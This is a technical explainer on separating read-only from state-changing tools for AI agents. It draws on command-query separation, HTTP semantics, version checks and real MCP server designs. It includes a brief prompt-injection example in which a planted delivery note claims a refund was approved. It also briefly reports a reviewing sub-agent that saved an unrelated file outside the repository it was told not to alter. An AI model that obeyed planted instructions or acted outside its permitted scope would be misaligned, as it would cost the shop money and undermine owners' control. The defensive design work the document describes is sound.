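# Separating read-only and state-changing tools for AI agents

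## Reading, changing state, and the command-query principle

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is a named function with typed arguments, such as one that takes an order number and returns the order. Some tools only look things up, while others cancel an order, send an email or pay out money. If the agent calls one of these others by mistake, a person has to undo the result, which may be impossible. Developers who separate read-only from state-changing tools can let the agent look things up freely but require a check before it changes anything. The idea is much older than language models. Software designers had a rule for it in the 1980s, and the protocol behind the web has its own version.

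### Agents, tools and servers

A language model only produces text, so the program around it must carry out actions such as looking up an order. At the start of a task, this program gives the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with a description of each tool and its arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured message containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or answers the user.

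The model outputs a request for a call, and ordinary software carries it out. This leaves room for a gate, meaning any check that a call must pass before it runs. A gate can be a person who clicks "approve", a policy rule such as a ceiling on refunds, or a missing permission. If the software has no permission to delete records, every delete call will fail, regardless of how many requests the model outputs.

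Developers used to write the connection between agent and tools separately for each application and each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol, gives them a common format. In MCP, the server is the program that offers the tools, and the client is the program on the agent's side that calls them. A server can run on the user's own laptop. When the client requests a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, description and arguments, and may include optional fields called annotations that describe how the tool behaves.

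### A support agent with six tools

Consider an online shop whose support agent answers customers' messages. The shop has given it six tools.

| Tool | What a call does | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| search_orders | Finds orders by customer name, email or date | Nothing |
| get_order | Returns one order with its items, address and status | Nothing |
| get_refund_policy | Returns the shop's rules on refunds | Nothing |
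| change_address | Replaces the delivery address on an order | The parcel goes somewhere else |
| cancel_order | Stops an order before it ships | The customer will not receive the goods |
| issue_refund | Sends money back to the customer | The shop has less money |

State is whatever persists after a call ends, such as the rows in an order database, the balance of an account or the messages in someone's inbox. A state-changing tool creates, alters, deletes, sends or pays for something. A read-only tool returns information and leaves the state that matters to the user unchanged. The definition is limited to state that matters to the user because almost no call leaves a computer exactly as it was. When an agent calls get_order, the shop's server probably writes a line to a log and may keep a copy of the order in memory to speed up the next lookup, but the customer's order does not change.

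This is why search_orders, get_order and get_refund_policy can run unattended. Suppose the agent calls get_order with the wrong number, or calls it five times for no good reason. The shop loses a moment of computing time, and the agent can simply try again. If the agent calls issue_refund with the wrong number, a stranger has the money, and the agent does not get it back by noticing the mistake. (Lookups do carry a risk of disclosure, since get_order puts a customer's home address in front of the model, but that is a different problem from unwanted change.)

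The same distinction appears in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. It separates tools for read-only actions from tools for "write" actions, which affect state. It also classifies agent systems by their permission (read-only, constrained write or write) and by whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted environment. A "deep research" agent counts as read-only in an untrusted environment, a coding agent in a trusted repository has write access, and an agent that operates a whole computer has write access in an untrusted environment. The support agent would fall under constrained write, because it can change an order only in the three ways the shop chose. The workshop's participants came up with seven ways to sort tools, one of which is based on whether an action's effects persist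 and whether anyone can reverse them. By that measure, change_address is a milder tool than issue_refund, because the agent can call it again with the old address.

### Meyer's rule

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, gave the general rule its best-known form. In *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, Meyer (1997) divided the operations on a software object into commands, which modify objects, and queries, which return information about them. Under his principle of command-query separation, no operation should do both. He put it informally as the rule that asking a question should not change the answer.

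Meyer separated commands from queries so that programmers could reason about a program by reading it. In mathematics, an expression and its value are interchangeable, so n + n always equals 2 × n. This may not hold if n is instead a function that adds one to a counter and returns the new count. If the counter starts at zero each time, 2 × n calls the function once and gives 2 × 1 = 2, while n + n calls it twice and gives 1 + 2 = 3. The results differ because each call changes what the next call returns.

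*Principles of Library Design* (Meyer, 2003) gives the example of getint, a C-style function that reads the next number from the input and returns it. Even if getint returns 2, getint plus getint is usually not 4, because the second call reads a new number. Meyer's remedy is to split the function into a command that moves on to the next number and a query that returns the number last read. A program can then repeat the query and get the same number each time.

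Fowler (2005) argues in *Command Query Separation* that separating queries from commands is useful in practice because programmers can confidently insert queries anywhere and change their order. They have to be more careful with operations that change state.

Inside a query, Meyer prohibited only what he termed abstract side effects, which are changes that can alter the result of a query available to some other part of the program. He allowed a function that finds the largest number in a list to move a cursor through the list, which it has to do, and then put the cursor back where it was. He also allowed an object for complex numbers to calculate a second set of coordinates the first time someone asks for them and store them for later. Both examples change something in memory without changing the result of any query that the rest of the program can make.

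Limiting the rule to changes visible from outside makes it usable but hard to enforce. A compiler can easily detect that a function changes something, but it can't easily determine whether the change is visible from outside, so Meyer described the principle as a precept for programmers rather than something to build into the language. Fowler came to a similar conclusion and thought it more reasonable to let programmers mark the operations that change state. The same problem arises with agent tools, because a name like get_order does not prove that the function only reads. Somebody has to check the code or trust its author.

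### The pop exception

The standard counterexample is the pop operation on a stack, a pile of items in which the last one in is the first one out. Pop removes the top item and returns it, so it is both a command and a query. An agent tool that worked this way would be a mixed tool, one that can both read and change state, either in a single call or depending on its arguments.

Meyer replaced pop with a query, item, which returns the top element, and a command, remove, which takes it off. Fowler agreed that this works but found pop too useful to give up, and he follows the principle only where he can. *CQS versus server generated IDs* (ploeh blog, 2014) also stops short of recommending the principle for all code.

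Separating reads from changes can also prevent data loss. Fluent C++'s *Why You Should Separate Commands from Queries* explains that a pop that returns its item can lose it. If the program fails while copying the item to the caller, the stack has already removed the item and the caller never receives it. The support agent would have the same problem with a tool that returned the next customer message and deleted it from the queue in one call. If the connection broke after the deletion but before the message arrived, nobody would answer that customer. With separate calls, the message stays in the queue until the agent has received it.

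One objection to the split is that if two programs share the stack, one could take an element away between the other's calls to `item` and `remove`. Meyer considered this a confusion. He argued that a program that wants two consecutive elements also needs to keep others out for a moment, so the system has to provide exclusive access whether or not it has a `pop`. His argument holds only if the system does provide exclusive access and the caller uses it. Otherwise, the combined operation is safer.

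Agent tools also depart from Meyer's rule in a less important way. Strictly, a command returns nothing, and a program must run a query afterwards to get the result. A tool like issue_refund will normally return a confirmation or an error, because the model needs the result before it writes to the customer. Lookups can still run unattended, because that depends on the rule's other requirement, that queries must not change state, and a refund tool that returns a receipt is still plainly a state-changing tool.

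Command Query Responsibility Segregation (CQRS), which Microsoft's developer magazine describes as a more recent formulation of Meyer's principle, extends the idea from single operations to whole systems. A CQRS system has one interface for queries and another for commands, and usually a separate data model behind each.

### Safe and idempotent methods on the web

HTTP, the protocol browsers and other programs use to request things from web servers, separates reading from changing state slightly differently. Every HTTP request has a method, a word such as GET or DELETE that indicates its purpose. The current standard, RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines two properties of methods that are relevant to this distinction.

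An HTTP method is safe if the client neither requests nor expects a change to the state of the resource it addresses. It is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. All safe methods are idempotent, but the reverse does not hold, as MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes. For example, deleting a file is idempotent because doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once, but it is not safe because it removes the file.

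| HTTP methods | Safe | Idempotent | Closest tools of the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, TRACE, QUERY | Yes | Yes | search_orders, get_order, get_refund_policy |
| PUT, DELETE | No | Yes | change_address, cancel_order |
| POST, PATCH | No guarantee | No guarantee | issue_refund |

Idempotence matters when the connection drops before the agent receives a reply, because the agent cannot determine whether the shop's server received the call. MDN's *Idempotent* gives this as the situation in which a client can safely repeat an idempotent request. The agent can repeat cancel_order, since a cancelled order stays cancelled. If it repeats issue_refund, the customer may get the money twice, unless the shop has built in some protection. Even a single call to cancel_order can still do harm if it cancels the wrong order.

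Whether an HTTP request is "safe" depends on what the client asked for, so a GET request can be safe even though the server logs it. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes the explanation from the preceding edition of the standard. Most servers log every request, and this counts as safe even though the log might fill the disk and crash the server, because the client did not ask for the log entry and is not accountable for it. In another example from the same passage, a click on an advertisement can be a safe request even though it often charges the advertiser.

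Meyer's test and HTTP's definition sometimes give different results. ploeh blog's *Applications and their side effects* (2015) describes industries where the law requires an audit record of every lookup. On a strict reading of Meyer, such a lookup is not a pure query if another part of the system can read the audit records, because each lookup changes what that part will find. Under HTTP's definition, it is safe. For an agent's tools, HTTP's definition is more practical for logs, since counting every log entry as a change would leave hardly any read-only tools. But it is too lenient in the advertisement example. A shop would want to know if its get_order tool triggered a paid credit check on every call, whoever was accountable.

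HTTP's newest safe method, QUERY, addresses a problem that tool designers will recognise. A GET request carries its search terms in the web address, which becomes awkward when the search is long or complicated, so many developers send searches by POST instead. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) observes that nobody can then tell from the request alone that it is only a search. QUERY carries its content the way POST does but is explicitly safe and idempotent, so software can repeat it automatically without risking half-finished changes. It is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026).

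### When the caller is an agent

These rules were developed around callers whose behaviour someone had decided in advance. A programmer writes the line that removes an item from a stack and can test it before anyone relies on it. On the web, a person typically presses a button before the browser sends a POST request. An older edition of the HTTP standard, which Bicking quotes, describes how browsers would present methods such as POST, PUT and DELETE in a special way to make the user aware of a possibly unsafe action. An approval gate does much the same for an agent.

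An agent chooses its own calls while the task is running. A customer who writes that a parcel still has not arrived has not asked for a cancellation, but the model might conclude that cancelling the order and starting again would help. HTTP's test of whether the client requested the change is not much use here, because the client is the agent, which did request it.

Agents also make a lot of calls. To settle one complaint, the support agent might search for the customer's orders, open four of them, read the refund policy and then issue a refund. If an employee had to approve every call, they would be interrupted seven times to check one decision. If the shop exempts read-only tools, the employee only has to approve the refund.

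An agent can also be misled by what it reads. An ordinary program that fetches an order just stores or displays the delivery note, but a language model may act on it. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in content the agent will read, written so that the agent takes it for instructions. A dishonest customer could write in the delivery note that a manager has already approved a full refund. NIST mentions filters on search results as one way to reduce this risk, but a filter has to recognise the planted text. Here the text arrives through get_order, which changes nothing, and the shop loses money only if the agent then calls issue_refund. A gate on issue_refund can stop that call even if nobody has noticed the note.

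## What the separation guarantees in theory

A gate on changes protects the shop only if no change can get around it. A short proof shows that none can, given a few assumptions. Most practical failures of the separation come from a tool or a gate that breaks one of these assumptions.

### An agent that can only read

Let s stand for the state, meaning everything in the shop's systems that matters to the shop and its customers, and let a stand for the arguments of a call. A tool is then a function f that takes a state and some arguments and gives a new state s′ and a result r:

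f(s, a) = (s′, r)

For get_order, a is the order number and r is the order. A tool is a query if s′ = s for every state s and every choice of arguments a. A tool that looks up an order when its "mode" argument is "view" and deletes the order when "mode" is "remove" is not a query, even if nobody has ever used it to delete anything.

Suppose an agent can call only queries. Let s₀ be the state at the start of the task and sₙ the state after n calls. For n = 0, the state is s₀ by definition. If sₙ = s₀, then sₙ₊₁ = s₀ too, because the next call is a query and leaves the state unchanged. By induction, sₙ = s₀ for every n, so the agent's calls never change the state.

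The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its calls. The model may misread the customer's message, go round in circles or obey a prompt injection in a delivery note, but every call available to it is still a query. The developer therefore has to check the tools, which are ordinary software, and does not have to predict the model. (Other people can still change the state in the meantime. If a warehouse worker ships the order while the agent is reading it, the agent did not cause that.)

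### Adding tools that change state

If the shop gives the same agent issue_refund, the result no longer holds, because the agent might call that tool at any point. A weaker result holds if every call to a state-changing tool has to pass a gate: the agent can change the state only through calls that pass. Between consecutive calls that pass, only queries run, so the induction applies and the state stays constant.

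In a longer support case, the agent makes 14 calls: four searches, seven order lookups, one reading of the refund policy, one change of address and one refund. If the shop gates only the changes instead of every call, an employee has to approve 2 calls instead of 14. At 20 seconds per approval, that takes 40 seconds instead of 4 minutes and 40 seconds. The protection against unwanted changes is the same, because the other 12 calls don't change anything. The time saved would be much smaller for an agent that mostly makes changes.

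These guarantees hold only if the gate covers every state-changing call, and a single mislabelled tool is enough to break them. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing authorization rules for agents, lists three conditions for its own guarantee: the software must check calls before they run, tools must perform only the effects that the developer declared, and the agent must not be able to alter the checking software or issue its own approvals. The last condition is hard to meet. *Agenra* uses Python objects within a single process to keep the agent away from the policy, but this does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so the guarantee would not cover an agent that could run such code in that process.

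Even a perfect gate only determines where changes can happen. If the shop's policy has no limit on refunds, the gate will let a £10,000 refund through.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the choice of state

The proof covers only the state that the developer chose to include in s. *ETAS* (2026), which proposes a programming language for agent systems, gives the example of a sub-agent of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that was asked to review changes to a code repository without altering anything. It left the repository's files unchanged, but it called an image generator and saved an unrelated picture elsewhere on the disk. That call was a query if s is the contents of the repository, but not if s is everything on the disk.

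Developers have to decide what counts as part of the state before they can label tools as read-only or state-changing. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents that use online services, takes a broad view. It divides tools into query tools and effect tools, and defines an effect as any observable, persistent or operationally consequential change outside the agent, including sending information.

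The other limit is that the proof covers integrity (nobody alters data without permission) but not confidentiality (nobody learns what they should not). It requires s′ = s but places no condition on r. An agent with only get_order could therefore read every order in the database and repeat the addresses to whoever is writing to it, without altering the orders.

An external read, such as fetching a web page, also sends its arguments outside the shop's systems. A developer could extend the proof to cover this by adding "what outsiders have received" to the state. Fetching a web page would then count as a state change, and the shop would have to gate it. For an agent that does research on the web, this would remove much of the saving from leaving queries ungated.

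### Repeating reads and running them in parallel

A query can run twice without harm because the second call starts from the same state as the first. It can also run alongside other queries. Lucassen's MIT doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), set out when a compiler can run two pieces of a program in either order, or at the same time, without changing what the program means. It can do so if the pieces do not interfere, meaning that neither may write to a place in memory that the other may read or write. Two reads never interfere, since neither writes.

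The support agent can therefore look up four orders at once and wait only as long as the slowest lookup takes. If it requests the same order twice and nobody has changed the order in between, the software can return the stored answer the second time. According to MDN, web browsers rely on the same property when they fetch pages before the user clicks.

Lucassen restricted this rule to programs in which nothing else is running. If another computation is updating a number while two reads retrieve it, the order of the reads affects what they return. This is always the case in a shop, because customers and warehouse staff keep changing orders. Parallel lookups still cannot damage an order, but they can return inconsistent information about it. For example, one may show the order waiting to ship and another, a moment later, may show the parcel on a lorry.

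*TomasuLLM* (2026), a system that speeds up agents by starting calls early, guards against outdated reads. It runs a file read while the agent's previous action is still in progress and records the file's version. It checks the version again before using the result. If an edit has replaced the file, the system discards the result and repeats the read in the normal order, so a wrong guess wastes one call. It does not start predicted edits early, because it would have to invent their content.

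### Stale reads and version checks

Splitting reads from writes allows the data to change between the two. An agent might read an order and decide to cancel it, but the order may ship before the agent sends the cancellation. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined by hand 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They excluded tasks built around prompt injection and those that need only one call. In 56 of the 66, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. They counted opportunities for such a change, which is weak evidence of how often one would occur. In their messaging environment, the gap between the two calls averaged only 1.7 seconds. An approval gate lengthens this gap, since an employee may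 take ten minutes to click "approve", and by then the order on the screen may be out of date.

One of their remedies was to combine the read and the write into a single tool, which greatly reduced the average gap, to 0.07 seconds, but did not eliminate it. The combined tool also breaks Meyer's rule against mixing the two, so an organization that gates changes would have to gate the lookup as well.

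A version check leaves the two calls separate. On the web it uses a label called an ETag, which the server attaches to a record and replaces whenever the record changes. Under NHS Wales' *Concurrency control*, a standard for the health service's programming interfaces, a client that wants to update a record sends back the label from its earlier read in a field named If-Match. The server carries out the update if the label is still current. It must refuse with error 412 if the label is out of date, and with error 428 if the client sent no label. In the shop, the agent would read order 5012 at version 17, the warehouse would ship the order, creating version 18, and the agent's request to cancel order 5012 at version 17 would fail. The agent can then read the order again and tell the customer that it is too late to cancel.

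The comparison has to happen inside the write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of check on a real database, with scripted changes timed to fall into the gap. When the software reread the record, approved it and then wrote, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. No writes were unsafe when the version check was built into the write.

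Version checks also stop many harmless calls. An alternative is to test the conditions that matter when the agent makes the change. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a data snapshot has passed validation and is waiting for an agent to promote it, meaning to release it for use. The test there would be whether the snapshot is valid, intact, permitted and not yet promoted.

| Change after the agent's read | Version afterwards | Version check | Condition check |
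|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | 18 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit field | 18 | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone adds a monitoring note elsewhere | 17 | Allows | Allows |

In 1,600 cases of harmless change, the version check blocked 80% of writes and the condition check blocked none. But the condition check catches only hazards that somebody thought to write down. When tested on five hazards that its conditions did not cover, it missed all five. For a support agent, the version check seems the better default, because a needless refusal usually requires only one more lookup and perhaps a second approval. On a record that changes every few seconds, though, the version check could keep the agent from finishing.

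The program around the model should hold the version number, not the model itself. In tests where models copied the number into their own requests, Phi-4-mini, a small open model, miscopied it in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the record had since changed to the version matching the wrong number, so the check passed when it should have failed. This let unsafe writes through in 14.7% of that model's decisions. When the software used the number it had recorded at the read, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes. The rate was 1.1% or less for models that copied the number faithfully, but there is no reason to depend on that.

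### Effect types and footprints

Dividing tools into read-only and state-changing puts a change of address in the same class as a refund, although the address is much easier to correct. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use four effect types instead, each with a rule for the agent. They devised the scheme for EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which they train and test small models.

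| Effect | Meaning | Example from a shop | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments and touches no state | Estimate a delivery date | Skip it if the answer is already at hand |
| Read | Looks at state and changes nothing | Get an order | Do not repeat it unless a write has come in between |
| Write | Changes state in a way the agent can correct later | Change a delivery address | Read the state first |
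| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Cancel an order, issue a refund | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Kovalenko and Redchych use "destructive" for any call that deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. This is wider than the usual meaning, which is a change that removes or overwrites something. Sending an email removes nothing, but it is destructive in their scheme because the agent cannot undo it once the recipients have read the message. Changing an address overwrites data but counts only as a write, because it is reversible. Under these rules the 14-call case would need one approval instead of two, and the shop would be relying on someone to notice a wrong address before the parcel leaves.

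Each tool also has a label for whether it is idempotent, since its effect type does not determine this. For example, cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, while adding an item to a basket is an ordinary write that should not run twice.

The last part of the scheme is the footprint, which lists the resources that a call reads and writes. In the support agent example, get_order for order 5012 would read "order:5012", and change_address for order 7731 would read and write "order:7731". These footprints don't overlap, so the calls can run at the same time. A search reads "order:\*", where the asterisk stands for any order, so it conflicts with every address change and the software must run the two in sequence. As a precaution, the software also uses the asterisk if an order number is still unknown when it plans the calls. Footprints also make it possible to check the rule that a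 write must follow a read of the same resource.

This is Lucassen's interference rule with records in place of memory. His thesis, which David Gifford supervised, proposed languages in which every expression has both a type, describing the value it may return, and an effect, describing what it may read or write. Lucassen and Gifford then published the approach in *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988). In the thesis, the programmer sorts memory into named regions, so that an effect might be "reads region A, writes region B". Effects refer to regions because a program often allocates exact memory locations only while it runs, and one variable name can stand for many locations. A footprint such as "order:\*" identifies a group of records in a shop's database, much as a region identifies a group of memory locations.

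The compiler in Lucassen's design checked the programmer's declared effects against the code. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies this kind of checking to agents. It uses Haskell, a programming language in which any function that performs input or output must be marked as doing so in its type. If a program asks an agent for a plain integer, the code that the agent supplies may do any calculation, but it may not access files or the network. The compiler therefore enforces the assumption that the induction depends on. Most agents, however, call tools on other organisations' servers. The agent's developer cannot compile or even see the code of those tools, and so has to take their declared effect types on trust.

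### Why one scale is not enough

Four effect types still form a ladder from harmless to irreversible. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that no single ladder can describe what a call does to the outside world. They distinguish five properties:

- **Idempotence:** whether a repeated call leaves the same state as a single one.
- **Invertibility:** whether another call can undo it.
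- **Timing and control of release:** when the effect reaches the outside world, and whether the agent can hold it back.
- **Determinism:** whether the same call in the same situation always has the same effect.
- **Commutativity:** whether two calls leave the same state in either order.

They argue that an operation can be commutative without being idempotent, and the reverse. Adding £10 to an account commutes with adding £5, since the order makes no difference, but it is not idempotent, since doing it twice adds £20. Deleting a file is idempotent, but it does not commute with copying the file, because the copy exists only if the copying came first. Which of the two is riskier depends on whether the danger is a repeated call or a second agent working on the same account or file. A label on a single tool can't express whether two calls commute, because that depends on both calls and sometimes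 on the state. Two withdrawals of £60 commute if the account holds £200, but if it holds £100, only the first to arrive will succeed.

Trofimov and Novikov list eight anomalies, which are ways a task can go wrong even when its tools work as designed.

| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice |
| Missing effect | The task finishes although a required action never took effect |
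| Orphaned compensation | The agent reverses an action without knowing whether it happened |
| Residue | An abandoned task leaves an effect behind |
| Premature effect | An effect goes out before the decision behind it is final |
| Contaminated speculation | A surviving action relies on another that the agent has since cancelled |
| Conflicting effects | Two separate tasks change the same thing, and the result depends on the order |
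| Phantom compensation | The agent reverses an action, but an outsider has already reacted to it |

The double refund after a dropped connection, described under idempotence, is a duplicated effect. If the connection drops while an agent is paying an invoice, sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice. Assuming that the payment worked could leave the invoice unpaid, which is a missing effect. Requesting a refund could mean asking for money that was never paid, which is an orphaned compensation. An employee at an approval gate could not choose any better, because the employee does not know the outcome either. The payment service has to make a safe choice possible. It could accept an identifier for each payment, so that it recognises a repeated request, or offer a lookup that returns the payment's status.

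Residue can occur even when every call returns a clear answer. An agent has €1,500 to book a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel, and both bookings succeed. Together they cost €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the €900 is lost. A person who saw the two requests separately could reasonably have approved both, since each was within the budget. If the airline and the hotel offer read-only price quotes, the agent can add up the cost before it books anything.

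## How tool providers split or bundle operations

Developers often connect their agents to tools that another company built. They can approve, hide or block operations only as that company has grouped them. If a server has one tool for looking up an order and another for cancelling it, the developer can restrict cancellations alone. If one tool does both, a gate that checks only tool names has to block both or allow both. Providers currently use four designs: one tool per operation, one general tool for reading and another for writing, a single tool that combines related operations, and a tool that runs whatever code the model writes.

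### Why lookups are tools at all

MCP has had a separate channel for reading since its release in November 2024. A server can offer resources, such as files or records, and the application on the user's side decides which to fetch and show to the model. Tools are operations that the model decides to call. This division depends on who starts the operation, so it does not match Meyer's commands and queries, and a provider can still publish a lookup as a tool.

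Providers publish many lookups as tools, probably because an agent finds out what it needs to read only while it is working. The shop's application could attach the refund policy before the model starts, but not order 5012, because nobody knows that this order matters until the model has read the customer's message and searched. GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, lists a tool for reading files, get_file_contents, in the documentation for its MCP server (GitHub, 2026). The server also offers some resources, and a file would be an obvious candidate for one.

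Davies (2026) points out in *Expose Only the MCP Tools You Choose* that a server sends the client all its tools at once and that MCP does not define a safe subset. (Davies writes for Zuplo, which sells software for filtering that list.) Lookups and changes therefore arrive together, and the provider's choice of tools determines how easily anyone can pick out the lookups.

### One tool per operation

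The most direct design gives every operation its own name, as in an MCP server for Mattermost, a workplace chat system. According to MCP Server Mattermost's *Building Agents*, each tool also carries exactly one of four labels.

| Label | What the tool does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| read | Retrieves data | list_public_channels, search_messages, get_user |
| write | Changes something within an existing channel | post_message, add_reaction, upload_file |
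| create | Opens a new channel or direct conversation | create_channel, create_direct_channel |
| delete | Removes something permanently | delete_message, delete_bookmark |

A developer can use the labels to build profiles. A "reader" gets only the read tools, which is enough for a bot that summarises the day's messages. A "writer" can also post, a "manager" can also create channels, and an "admin" can also delete things.

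This ladder ranks calls by the kind of object they affect, which doesn't always match how much harm they can do. A writer can post a message to 500 people, who may read it before anyone deletes it, while opening an empty channel requires the higher rank of manager. Under Kovalenko and Redchych's effect types, the message would fall in the most dangerous class because it reaches other people. But each operation has its own name, so a developer who disagrees with the ladder can choose a different set of tools.

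In MCP Server Mattermost's examples, the agent's own program filters the tools. The server still offers every tool, so a profile limits which tools the model receives but not which ones the server will run.

### One tool for reading and one for writing

The payments company Stripe has a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that offers agents more than 100 operations, from retrieving a customer to voiding an invoice. The server bundles these operations into two tools. The `stripe_api_read` tool sends any GET request to Stripe's programming interface, and `stripe_api_write` sends any POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE request. Two more tools, `stripe_api_search` and `stripe_api_details`, help the agent find the right request and its parameters.

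Stripe divides its tools by HTTP method. This split is cautious, since some POST requests change nothing that matters. For example, an agent has to use the write tool to preview an invoice, even though a preview charges nobody.

An earlier version of Stripe's server had a separate entry for each operation, such as coupons.read and refunds.create. In June 2026, Davies counted 11 tools on the server, seven of them read-only. The other four included stripe_api_write and a separate create_refund tool. Stripe has since dropped create_refund, and agents now request refunds through stripe_api_write.

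The two general tools still make it easy to restrict an agent to reading. When Davies put a filter in front of Stripe's server that allowed only the seven read-only tools, a direct call to create_refund failed with the error for a nonexistent method. Allowing some changes but not others is harder. A filter based on tool names cannot let an agent update a customer's details while blocking refunds, because both are now calls to stripe_api_write. Blocking create_refund by name would not have reliably prevented refunds in June either, because stripe_api_write, as Davies describes it, already covered every POST request in Stripe's interface, including refunds.

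Stripe therefore has its own approval step, which depends on the action. If an agent working on a user's behalf requests a refund, Stripe can return a link to a page where the user reviews the details. When the user clicks "Approve", Stripe gives the agent an approval token, and the user tells the agent to try again. Requests expire after 24 hours if nobody approves them. Sending money, moving it between balances and converting currency can require the same approval.

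This requirement does not apply by default to cancelling a subscription or voiding an invoice, although an account can have extra approval rules. The main check on these actions is the approval prompt in the user's own client. That prompt shows the tool name stripe_api_write whatever the agent is about to do, so the user has to read the arguments to see which action it is.

A provider can also leave an operation out. Fintoc, a payments provider, says in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that it deliberately has no tool for some actions, so that an agent cannot take them. It makes an exception for refunds because the money goes back to the customer who paid and the user can cancel a refund while it is pending. By contrast, Stripe, which also handles payments, includes refunds on its short list of actions that need a person.

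### Merged operations on one side of the line

GitHub took a middle course between splitting and bundling operations. Its server used to have a separate tool for each action an agent might take on an issue (a report of a bug or a task) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). In October 2025, GitHub replaced six lookup tools with one, pull_request_read, whose "method" argument selects the lookup (GitHub, 2025). Two weeks later, it merged 13 more tools into four (GitHub, 2025).

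| Earlier tools | Merged tool | Values of "method" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lookups on pull requests | pull_request_read | get, get_files, get_status, get_diff, get_reviews, get_review_comments |
| 4 lookups on issues | issue_read | get, get_comments, get_labels, get_sub_issues |
| create_issue, update_issue | issue_write | create, update |
| 3 tools for changing sub-issues | sub_issue_write | add, remove, reprioritize |
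| 4 tools for changing reviews | pull_request_review_write | create, submit_pending, delete_pending |

The two rounds turned 19 tools into five, none of which both reads and changes records. By June 2026, pull_request_read had grown to nine lookups while remaining a single tool. GitHub applied the same separation to new features. In January 2026, it added get_copilot_job_status, which checks its coding agent's progress, as a separate tool from those that assign the agent work (GitHub, 2026).

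The merged tools hide differences between kinds of change. The label_write tool can create, update or delete a label, so a gate that stops only deletions has to check the "method" argument as well as the tool's name. This is feasible, since GitHub's server already applies rules to pairs such as issue_read:get and issue_read:get_comments in its "lockdown mode", which withholds content written by outsiders in public repositories. But a client that records approvals by tool name will not distinguish creating a label from deleting one.

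### GitHub's read-only mode

Each of GitHub's tools is either read-only or state-changing, so GitHub can offer a switch that removes all the state-changing tools at once. If it had merged issue_read and issue_write into a single "issue" tool, the switch would have to either remove the agent's ability to read issues or leave its ability to change them.

The user turns on read-only mode when connecting to the server or starting it. For the version that GitHub hosts, GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* lists two ways to do this, a header named X-MCP-Readonly or an address containing "/readonly". For a copy on the user's own machine, the equivalents are the --read-only option and the GITHUB_READ_ONLY setting. The mode overrides other settings, so a write tool stays off even if the user has asked for it by name.

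Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a test of read-only mode on a local copy of the GitHub MCP server. The server left the write tools out of the list it sent to the client. When the tester called `create_repository` anyway, the server replied that the tool was unknown. This restriction is stronger than the Mattermost profiles because the server itself rejects the call.

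The test also included a look at the source code, which shows that the server decides which tools to remove by reading each tool's readOnlyHint annotation. It removes any tool without the annotation, so a forgotten annotation can make a read-only tool unavailable but cannot let the agent make changes. A state-changing tool wrongly marked as read-only would stay available, so Classmethod recommends also giving the server an access token with narrow permissions.

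Users get fewer interruptions in return. A GitHub guide to the hosted server notes that VS Code, a widely used code editor, skips its permission prompts for read-only tools because they make no changes. The same guide mistakenly recommends a read-only setup for tasks that include commenting on pull requests. Posting a comment is a change, so read-only mode removes the tools for it. This is an easy mistake to make because a comment doesn't change any code.

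About 17% of users turn on the server's read-only mode, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. The post does not explain how this was measured, and the figure is a poor guide to how many people want protection from unwanted changes. Some of the other 83% presumably use the server to open issues and pull requests, which the mode would prevent, and others may rely on approval prompts or restricted tokens. Still, the figure shows that a substantial minority of users find a read-only agent useful enough to set one up.

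GitHub separates reading from changing state more sharply in its agentic workflows, which run agents automatically on a repository. The agent uses the GitHub tools to read and makes changes through a separate mechanism named Safe Outputs, which has its own authentication.

### One tool that runs code

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has a much larger interface, with over 2,500 operations. In February 2026 it launched a server with just two tools, which Carey describes in *Code Mode*. The agent calls `search` with a short JavaScript program that looks through the description of Cloudflare's interface and returns the relevant operations. It then calls `execute` with another program, which sends requests to Cloudflare and returns the result. Both programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to files and, by default, no access to the wider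 internet.

In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent searches for the relevant operations, checks the details of one and uses `execute` to list the existing rules. It can then write a program that reads the rules and changes their sensitivity in a single call.

Cloudflare's tool list no longer separates read-only operations from state-changing ones. The search tool only reads, but execute can list, rewrite or delete the rules, with the same tool name and description for each operation. Cloudflare has since added a third tool, docs, which searches its documentation and is also read-only, but execute still handles both reads and changes.

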